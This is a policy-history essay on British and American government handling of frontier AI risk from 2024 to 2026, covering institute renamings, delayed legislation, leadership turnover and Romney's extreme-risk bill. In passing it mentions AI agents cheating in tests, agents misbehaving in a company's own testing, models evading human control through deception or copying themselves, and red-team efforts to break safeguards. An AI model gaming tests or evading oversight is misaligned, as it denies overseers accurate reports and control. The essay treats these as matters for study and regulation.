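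During the same weeks, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, announcing the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other DSIT programs. Kyle also told it to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

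TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* linked the new name to the delayed bill and reported that some people saw a turn away from caution. They had reason for suspicion, because the previous month's Action Plan made little mention of safety. Kyle maintained that the work had not changed, and told Parliament that the listed priorities were ones the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

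The renaming did little harm to work on AI catastrophic risk. Biological weapons and cyberattacks stayed at the top of the institute's list of risks, and bias had never been its main focus. Loss of control came near the end of both documents, but Kyle included it, citing a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves. The new work on fraud and child abuse is more concerning, because these crimes are common and could easily take staff away from work on catastrophic risk.

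The summer of 2025 also passed without a bill. In September Starmer reshuffled his Cabinet after his deputy, Angela Rayner, resigned over unpaid property tax on a flat. Although her resignation had nothing to do with AI, the reshuffle moved Kyle from DSIT to the business department. Liz Kendall, previously at the Department for Work and Pensions, replaced him as technology secretary.

The reshuffle does not explain the missing law, because the bill was already late when Kyle moved. He had spent 14 months in the job with a manifesto commitment behind him, and had missed all three dates for the bill, in July 2024, autumn 2024 and summer 2025. He had personally promised the law and still could not get it into Parliament, so the obstacle must have been above him, in the priorities of Starmer's government and its worries about Washington.

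### The bill under Kendall

Within days of Kendall's appointment, PoliticsHome published an appeal for her to finally deliver the bill. The government's answers instead became vaguer. In the House of Lords on 17 November 2025, a minister would not confirm the timing of "any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

On 3 December Kendall made her first appearance as secretary of state before the Commons science committee. She told MPs that two of her three main priorities concerned AI and technology, including their use in public services, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s AI and technology obsession overplayed* (2025). Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), drawing on Politico, reported that she had by then all but confirmed there would be no AI bill. Ministers hoped to use the Online Safety Act against harms from AI,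 and an amendment to a policing bill against AI-generated images of child abuse, while UK AISI would continue its work.

None of these measures replaced what Kyle had promised. The first two deal with harmful content and don't give the state access to frontier models before release. The third preserved an institute that still depended on the companies' consent.

Instead of the bill, Kendall's department offered the principle that regulators should control most AI systems "at the point of use", according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. A medical regulator, for example, would oversee AI in hospitals, and a financial regulator AI in banks. This makes sense when a known organization uses a system for a known purpose, such as diagnosis or credit scoring, but it works badly for catastrophic risk. No regulator oversees a terrorist who asks a model for help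 with a pathogen, and a model that escapes its developer's control may do damage before anyone has put it to use. Only the developer can prevent either, and point-of-use regulation largely does not cover developers.

The government seemed to accept part of this. In its answer, it called for regulating the "vast majority" of systems in that way, which left room for exceptions, and promised to act if evidence required it. An opinion article in Computer Weekly in spring 2026 pointed out that ministers had themselves indicated a need for new primary legislation on frontier AI.

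Polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found strong public support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to Influence. But people who want a regulator may not vote on the issue, and ministers seem to have judged that dropping the bill would do them little political harm.

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, covered cybersecurity, health data, police use of facial recognition and digital identity. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reported that it did not include an AI bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the approach as embedding AI in reforms of particular sectors. One bill would create "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can test products, including AI, under relaxed rules. By then Starmer was fighting to stay in office, and a controversial law on American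 technology companies would have been an odd use of his remaining authority.

### Burnham breaks up DSIT

Kendall answered questions from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 July 2026, according to *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Within a fortnight, Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, became prime minister and abolished her department, DSIT, as he appointed his first Cabinet. Kendall and Kyle both left the government. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, stepped down for personal reasons.

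Kanishka Narayan, the MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, was the exception. He had been minister for AI opportunities, a junior post at DSIT (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Burnham made him the first AI minister to attend Cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). Ministers who attend Cabinet rank below its full members. Narayan could speak when Cabinet discussed AI, but he did not have his own department.

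The government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* sets out where DSIT's work went. Ball and the Computer Weekly article *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* give more detail.

| Former DSIT work | New home from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office |
| AI strategy | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| AI adoption across the civil service | Cabinet Office |
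| Government Digital Service and the government's AI incubator | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Cybersecurity policy and online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science funding, emerging technologies and business use of AI | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Ministers defended the change as a way to strengthen the center of government. Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, argued that AI now required a "whole-of-government approach from the centre", Computer Weekly reported. The argument has considerable merit, because AI affects defense, policing, health and foreign policy, and a prime minister can give orders to the ministers in charge of them, while a technology secretary cannot. Ball notes that the Government Digital Service, which put public services online after 2011, succeeded early on because the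 Cabinet Office could make reluctant departments cooperate. Gavin Freeguard, a former program director at the Institute for Government, said DSIT also suffered from low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to American technology companies.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop argued against dismantling the department. She conceded that DSIT had at first lacked influence over other departments, but argued that if Burnham thought it was weak, he should have backed it. DSIT had just recovered from the upheaval of its creation when he put its staff through another reorganization, and such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. DSIT had also been able to consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. Now Narayan's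 responsibilities were split between two departments, and the digital service belonged to neither.

Other critics expected delay. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, welcomed Narayan's promotion but worried that the move would disrupt work on regulation.

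Dunlop and Ball draw opposite lessons from the Government Digital Service. Dunlop points out that it struggled to transform government from the Cabinet Office, while Ball says it once thrived there. The most likely way to reconcile them is that being near the prime minister helps a team as long as the prime minister takes an interest in its work.

Most of the objections to the break-up concerned digital services, science and regulation. UK AISI moved as a single unit, so it avoided the worst of the fragmentation, and it gained direct access to the prime minister. But it no longer has a secretary of state who could defend its budget against an indifferent prime minister, so its political support now depends more heavily on one person.

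The new center also quickly lost an expert, Jade Leung, who was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of UK AISI, and had helped build the institute's research program. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The government announced no successor as the prime minister's adviser.

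### An institute without a law

Burnham began to campaign on AI abroad within about two months. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. Burnham also promised his party's conference that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to put AI "centre stage".

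Narayan sounded less interested in rules at home. He told a conference event that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build one and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

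This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train on material they own or license, and those who copy without permission usually face a civil claim from the copyright owner, not a criminal charge. More importantly, the dangerous models will reach Britain from abroad. A ban on building them in Britain, even if one existed, would not reveal what an American model can do or stop criminals from using it against a British hospital.

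The weakness of relying on consent became clear the same month, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

The bill that Labour planned for autumn 2024 would have addressed this problem, though it might not have solved it. If a British statute conflicted with a request from the American president, an American company could well side with the president or delay its British release. But a company that refused would at least have been breaking the law, and Britain would have had something to negotiate with besides its good relations.

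By other measures UK AISI was doing well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with attracting technical experts despite paying less than private companies. Other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for testing models. Ten other countries have founded similar bodies. By then the institute had survived a change of governing party, a new name, three technology secretaries and the abolition of its parent department.

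UK AISI survived largely because keeping it required no decision. It had a budget, a staff and results that successive ministers found useful, and a minister who wanted to close it would have had to explain why. Legal advice to leave it alone was also always easy to find. A bill, by contrast, needs somebody to win it a place in the King's Speech, defend it against the Treasury and the companies, and see it through both houses of Parliament. Any minister along the way can stop it by doing nothing, and an excuse to postpone the bill was always easy to find.

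Calls in Parliament for an AI law continued. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws on both houses, called for comprehensive AI legislation with heavier duties for riskier systems. The government replied on 20 November by emphasizing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Kendall had given the same answer a year earlier, under a different prime minister and a different set of departments.

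### Burnham's call for human control

Ten days later Burnham's tone changed. On 29 November the directors of UK AISI, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned him about the pace of AI development in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute published. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript.

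The directors reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were unsure how far this would go and whether AI might build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability "to oversee and control them". Burnham also told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had made the subject hard to avoid.

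Burnham concluded that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies. Developers should also build AI for beneficial purposes and keep it from people who would misuse it. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement did not give UK AISI's share.

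Burnham credited Sunak by name for founding UK AISI. The praise was deserved, because a Labour prime minister had based his main statement on AI on advice from a body that a defeated Conservative had created three years earlier. Without it, he would have had to rely on what the AI companies told him. He also spoke to company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and told MPs that some people in the industry were themselves asking for intervention.

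Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter reports that the government has set no timetable for a bill. The separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten rules for essential services and data centers, but Burnham accepted that it does not fully deal with AI.

There are sensible reasons to start abroad. Most frontier developers are outside Britain, so a British law could reach them only through their business in Britain. An agreement among the G20 would cover far more of the industry. Common principles would also spare companies conflicting national rules.

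But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, whose president had already rejected controls on superintelligence. As Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to put safeguards in place sooner. Britain can legislate at home while it pursues a G20 agreement. California passed its law on frontier models without waiting for a treaty, and a short British act giving UK AISI a right to test models would not conflict with any of the four principles. Two of them, incident reporting and independent checks, overlap heavily with what Labour promised in 2024 to require by law.

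Waiting also carries a political risk, as Sunak's defeat showed. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. If the government delays a bill until after the Manchester summit, it will have less than two years to pass it before voters can replace the whole government again.

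## Change of administration: the US executive from Biden to Trump

A new American president replaces several more layers of officials than a new British government, which replaces ministers but leaves the civil service in place. Political appointees hold about 4,000 federal jobs, and nearly all of them leave with the president who appointed them. Hogarth was still chairing UK AISI after Labour won in 2024, whereas the director of the American institute left within three weeks of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

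American policy was also easier to undo. Biden's main act on AI was an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. An order can use only the powers that existing law gives the president, but a president can issue one, or cancel a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress. This allowed Biden to act quickly in 2023 and Trump to reverse him on his first day in office.

### What Biden's order required

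Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Most of its text concerned other subjects, including privacy, discrimination, immigration and jobs. The duties on frontier developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. The Commerce Department had 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models report on:

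- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the models' weights (the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run a copy), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until official guidance existed, these included any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, exploited software flaws or could copy itself.

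The order provisionally covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable in theory of 10^20 calculations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days. Experts did not think that any model public in October 2023 had crossed that threshold, so Biden's rules were aimed at future models.

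The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception, so it covered loss of control as well as misuse. But it only required developers to tell the government what they were doing. They did not need permission to train or release a model, and the order gave no agency a new power to stop them.

### Who carried it out

Much of this work fell to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Her department collected the reports, and one of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the testing guidance and housed the new US AI Safety Institute. In the White House, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff (no relation to the Senate champion Jack Reed), chaired a council that kept the agencies to their deadlines. Ben Buchanan advised on AI, and Arati Prabhakar ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which wrote rules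 for screening orders of synthetic DNA to stop customers from buying the genes of a dangerous virus. Reed, Buchanan and Prabhakar influenced the result but are not among the nineteen champions, because they were carrying out Biden's instructions.

Elizabeth Kelly also came from the Biden White House. Raimondo named her director of the institute on 7 February 2024, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to Akin's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Kelly's official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), credits her with the order's domestic parts, on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. The specialist in catastrophic risk was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom Raimondo made head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

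### Revocation on the first day

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and undo anything that impeded American dominance in AI.

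By then the agencies had finished much of the work. Commerce had begun to demand reports from developers in January 2024, Prabhakar's office had published its DNA screening rules, and NIST had issued guidance on the risks of generative AI. But Commerce never issued a final version of the regulation it proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, and NIST's guidance on preventing misuse of the most powerful models was still a draft.

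Revoking the order did not close the institute, because Commerce had set it up within NIST and the order did not mention it by name. Kelly had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let her staff test their models before release, Insurance Journal reported. The agreements were voluntary, and neither company withdrew when the order was revoked.

Trump therefore removed the compulsory part of Biden's policy and kept the voluntary part. This changed little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already giving the institute more than the order had required. It mattered more for companies with no testing agreement, such as Elon Musk's xAI. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reports that xAI had stayed out of the group of companies that helped the institute write standards. After Trump removed the requirement, xAI had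 no federal duty to report its test results, and it did not agree to government testing until May 2026, more than a year later.

### The institute loses its director and its name

Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025. She gave no public reason but said in a farewell post that the institute's mission remained vital. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had already left to run a private standards body, so both the institute and its parent agency lacked permanent heads.

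Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted workers on probation, which usually lasts a year in American agencies. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff had joined within the past year, so the cuts could have removed most of them, even though the criterion had nothing to do with AI. Meyer judged that the institute was "effectively done for".

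That prediction was wrong. The institute kept testing, and Christiano was still there in the summer of 2026. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, may have helped, though it is not clear whether he intervened over the dismissals. He had said publicly that he wanted the kind of work the institute did. At his confirmation hearing, he called NIST an essential hub of knowledge and promised to promote American AI standards with a "light-touch model".

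In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Its duties, according to NIST's page for the center, include guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

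Most of the testing program continued despite the new language. In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five aims for CAISI, including spreading AI through the economy and tracking competition with China. None used the word "safety"; the closest was to support the secure deployment of American AI. But according to the same slides, CAISI was testing models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, and chairing a task force on these risks that included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Kelly's institute had founded that task force in November 2024. CAISI's agreements with developers allowed its staff to ignore the companies' terms of service when trying to break the models' safeguards. CAISI had also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, which is directly relevant to loss of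 control.

Who ran the center during this period is harder to establish. Craig Burkhardt became NIST's acting director in January 2025, according to NIST's *Our Leadership Team*, which gave him formal responsibility for the center. In March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented its work to the advisory committee. CAISI seems to have gone about 14 months without a prominent director of its own, while NIST's acting director was responsible for the whole agency. The testing continued, so a technical body can evidently manage without a prominent director for a while, but no senior official had the job of arguing for its findings elsewhere in government.

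### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out within days. The department told Mitchell that it had picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork, and it thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* summarizes a different account from The Washington Post, in which Burns was already director and officials asked him to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic.

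The Post's explanation is more convincing because Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defense secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department never said what was wrong with Burns. It could fairly have argued that someone fresh from Anthropic should not judge Anthropic's models, or its competitors', but it did not. Such a rule would also exclude many people who know how to test frontier models, since most of them learned it at the companies that build them.

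His replacement, Chris Fall, was a government scientist with no such ties. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Within weeks, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department confirmed that it had renegotiated the existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On paper, CAISI could now examine models from five leading developers, up from two under Biden.

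Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks (Axios' *Scoop*). Yet when the department introduced him in April as the "next Director" who would provide scientific leadership, it mentioned no time limit. CyberScoop asked about the circumstances and got no details. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took over as acting head of CAISI. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University.

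| Head | Time in post | Explanation for the departure |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | None given; the administration had changed |
| No prominent director | February 2025 to April 2026 | |
| Collin Burns | About four days in April 2026 | Commerce preferred another candidate; press reports cite his work at Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Commerce called the appointment temporary |
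| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Also runs NIST |

Kelly's departure is the only one in the table that coincided with a change of president. Burns and Fall both left under the administration that had chosen them.

### A bystander to the biggest decision

The turnover mattered most in June 2026, when the government first decided to take frontier models off the market. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had complained about regulation in the name of national security, imposed export controls on Anthropic by letter, and the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as in effect a licensing regime. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licensing for advanced models three years earlier, but never got a vote on it.

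CAISI was the part of the Commerce Department best able to judge how dangerous the models were. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI staff appear to have tested Mythos days before the withdrawal, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence. The outcome depended on a contest among people with access to Trump, including Lutnick, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to help restore access to the models.

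Transformer points out that nobody in government or industry is legally required to listen to CAISI. That was also true under Kelly. A better-known director who was settled in the job and trusted by the White House might have been included in discussions anyway.

On 2 June Trump signed an order that told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some secrecy is justified because a report on how a model breaks into computer systems can help people who want to do the same. But CAISI already shared sensitive results with developers in confidence and published the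 rest, so it did not need to pause all its public reports to keep the dangerous details secret.

Objections came from both parties. Budd (2026), the North Carolina Republican who had joined Ed Markey's bills on biological threats in 2023, wrote on 26 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick to explain the loss of two directors and the missing reports. Khanna (2026) also cited an exception to the halt, a joint assessment in July by CAISI and UK AISI, which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. An American administration would be glad to publish such a finding about a Chinese model, so the exception does little to reassure anyone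 worried that officials will hide bad news about American ones.

### Moving closer to the White House

By the autumn CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

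Transformer's figures, from the summer, show a somewhat smaller gap. They add half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, bringing the US total to about $15 million, and put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The gap predates Trump's second term and was already tenfold in the summer of 2024, when Biden was president and Raimondo ran the Commerce Department. Congress sets the appropriation, and Raimondo's support had not persuaded it to provide much money.

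The move toward the White House began earlier than the November article suggests. In October, The Information reported that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information also reported that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month Burns arrived and left. Budd's June letter fits this account, because he addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and copied Lutnick.

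A White House official gave The Information a practical reason, saying that coordination with Commerce had gone badly and that the center's leaders needed to be nearer to the people making decisions on AI. The events of June support this explanation, since CAISI had tested the models at issue but barely affected the outcome. Some observers told the Associated Press that the center could gain prominence and perhaps money from the connection.

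Critics of the move fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. They have evidence too, since the White House had reportedly forced out a director over his former employer, and someone in the administration had stopped the public reports. Evaluators who report to the president's aides will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president.

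Four months after UK AISI moved into the Cabinet Office, its directors published their warning to Burnham, so being close to a leader evidently need not silence a testing body. The American center cannot yet publish such a warning, so outsiders have no way to tell whether its new position has given it influence or put it under closer supervision.

### Trump's own AI officials

The people who shaped Trump's AI policy were also leaving. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, stepped down in March 2026, according to 张's article *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He joined the president's council of outside science advisers. When Fall left in July, Straight Arrow News ran the headline *Third AI leader out in a year*. Two less prominent figures were also leaving in June, according to Axios: Sriram Krishnan,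 who had designed much of the administration's AI agenda with Sacks, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy.

Sacks and Krishnan had worked for faster development and for federal preemption of state AI laws. Their departure weakened the opponents of regulation inside the White House, although Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council kept arguing their case. This turnover among skeptics may have helped Bessent and Lutnick to act in June.

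On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, whose members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Reuters describes Clayton's task as coordinating federal efforts to keep American leadership in AI. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also asked his council of science advisers, which Sacks had joined, for a report on risks.

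None of these officials clearly passes the four tests for a champion. Sacks fails because he used his position mainly to oppose new rules. Burns had no time to do anything, and Fall, like Kelly before him, did work that was part of the job.

Lutnick has the best record of using formal power. He imposed the export controls, and his department signed the new testing agreements. But he used little political capital, because Anthropic was already the administration's opponent and colleagues praised the move. He has justified CAISI's work by citing innovation, security and American leadership, and has not focused on mass harm as Sunak and Romney did.

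Bessent's motives were closer to those of an official championing catastrophic-risk policy. He took concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial system to Wiles, and a model that could disable banks could plausibly cause mass harm. His involvement also led to a falling-out with Cairncross, who believed that the Treasury had intruded on his job. But Bessent's formal role in testing came from Trump's June order, and he soon helped to get the models back on the market. On this record he is a borderline case at best, though a reader who counts a threat to the banking system as catastrophic might include him.

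Clayton had been in charge for two months by early December, too short a time to judge, and his mandate was assigned to him. Trump used more formal power than any of them, through the June order and the new task force, but his statements about the danger changed so often in 2026 that it is hard to credit him with naming it. The nearest thing to a champion of CAISI in Washington was therefore Senator Budd, who was outside the executive. He qualified in 2024, belongs to the president's party, and has a term that runs until January 2029. He could ask but not order the White House to let the center publish.

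## Retirement: Romney and the Senate's extreme-risk bill

Of the eight senators on the list of champions in April 2024, only Mitt Romney left the Senate the following January. Romney, a Utah Republican and his party's presidential candidate in 2012, announced on 13 September 2023 that he would not run again. His term ended on 3 January 2025, so his colleagues had almost 16 months' notice, compared with the six weeks Sunak's ministers had between the calling of the 2024 election and their defeat.

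With that much notice, a senator can find a colleague to take over an issue, make that colleague the lead sponsor of the next bill and pass on experienced staff, but can't make the colleague follow through.

Retirement may have helped Romney begin his work on AI catastrophic risk, though it also cut that work short. He no longer needed donors or primary voters, which made it easier to take up a subject with few supporters, but his colleagues knew that he could not return a favor after January 2025. His main work on the subject all dates from his retirement announcement or later: a hearing that same month, a framework in April 2024 and a bill in his last weeks in office.

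### The framework of April 2024

Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group on 16 April 2024. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Reed, they described it as the first in Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced AI, by which they meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks.

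The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The framework covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and were general-purpose or intended for work in one of the four dangerous fields. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would report big customers and check who they were. Developers would notify a federal overseer before training, build in safeguards, and obtain a license before release. Licenses would come in tiers, so that developers could let anyone download a low-risk model but might have to limit a riskier one to vetted customers.

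The senators left open who the overseer would be. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body like the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks.

They also asked for comments by 17 May. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, submitted its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) on the last day. It praised the framework but advised the senators, unsuccessfully, to cover loss of control as well as misuse, because a highly autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well.

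### What the bill would have done

Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on 19 December 2024. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had joined the four original sponsors. The bill's title and Romney's language both suited a Washington preparing for Trump's return. In April he had spoken of risks to "national security and our humanity at large", but the December release from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, quoted him only on national security.

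The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) kept the 10^26 threshold and added radiological weapons to the list of risks. It placed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an official whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. It also authorized $50 million for the office, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. That was five times the annual funding that the government's existing testing center was receiving by 2026.

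The office would design a standard evaluation, which the sponsors called a take-home test. A developer would run it before releasing a model and send in the results. The head of the office could then open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. Reviewers would compare the model with a baseline of what a person could do toward such an attack without access to any frontier model. If the model added to the danger and the developer had not done enough to reduce it, the office could forbid the release. It would have to give reasons, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

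The bill was weaker than the framework in one important respect, because developers would not need a license. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in their summary, so a model could go ahead unless the office objected. The text did not expressly require developers to wait for the review to end, although the commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The office could demand further materials, but it would start from the company's own test results.

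In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The text supports the claim about misuse but not the one about misalignment. The bill barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond the five listed risks, and left other dangers to a study every two years. The review applied only when a developer wanted to give outsiders access, so it would not have covered agents that misbehaved during a company's own tests, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

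Even so, the bill provided for a deadline, a stated standard of risk, a written explanation and a route of appeal. Anthropic could have used these procedures in June 2026, when Lutnick imposed export controls on its models by letter. Such procedures protect companies from arbitrary decisions and make it harder for a president's allies to get a dangerous model approved by calling the right person.

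### Fifteen days to live

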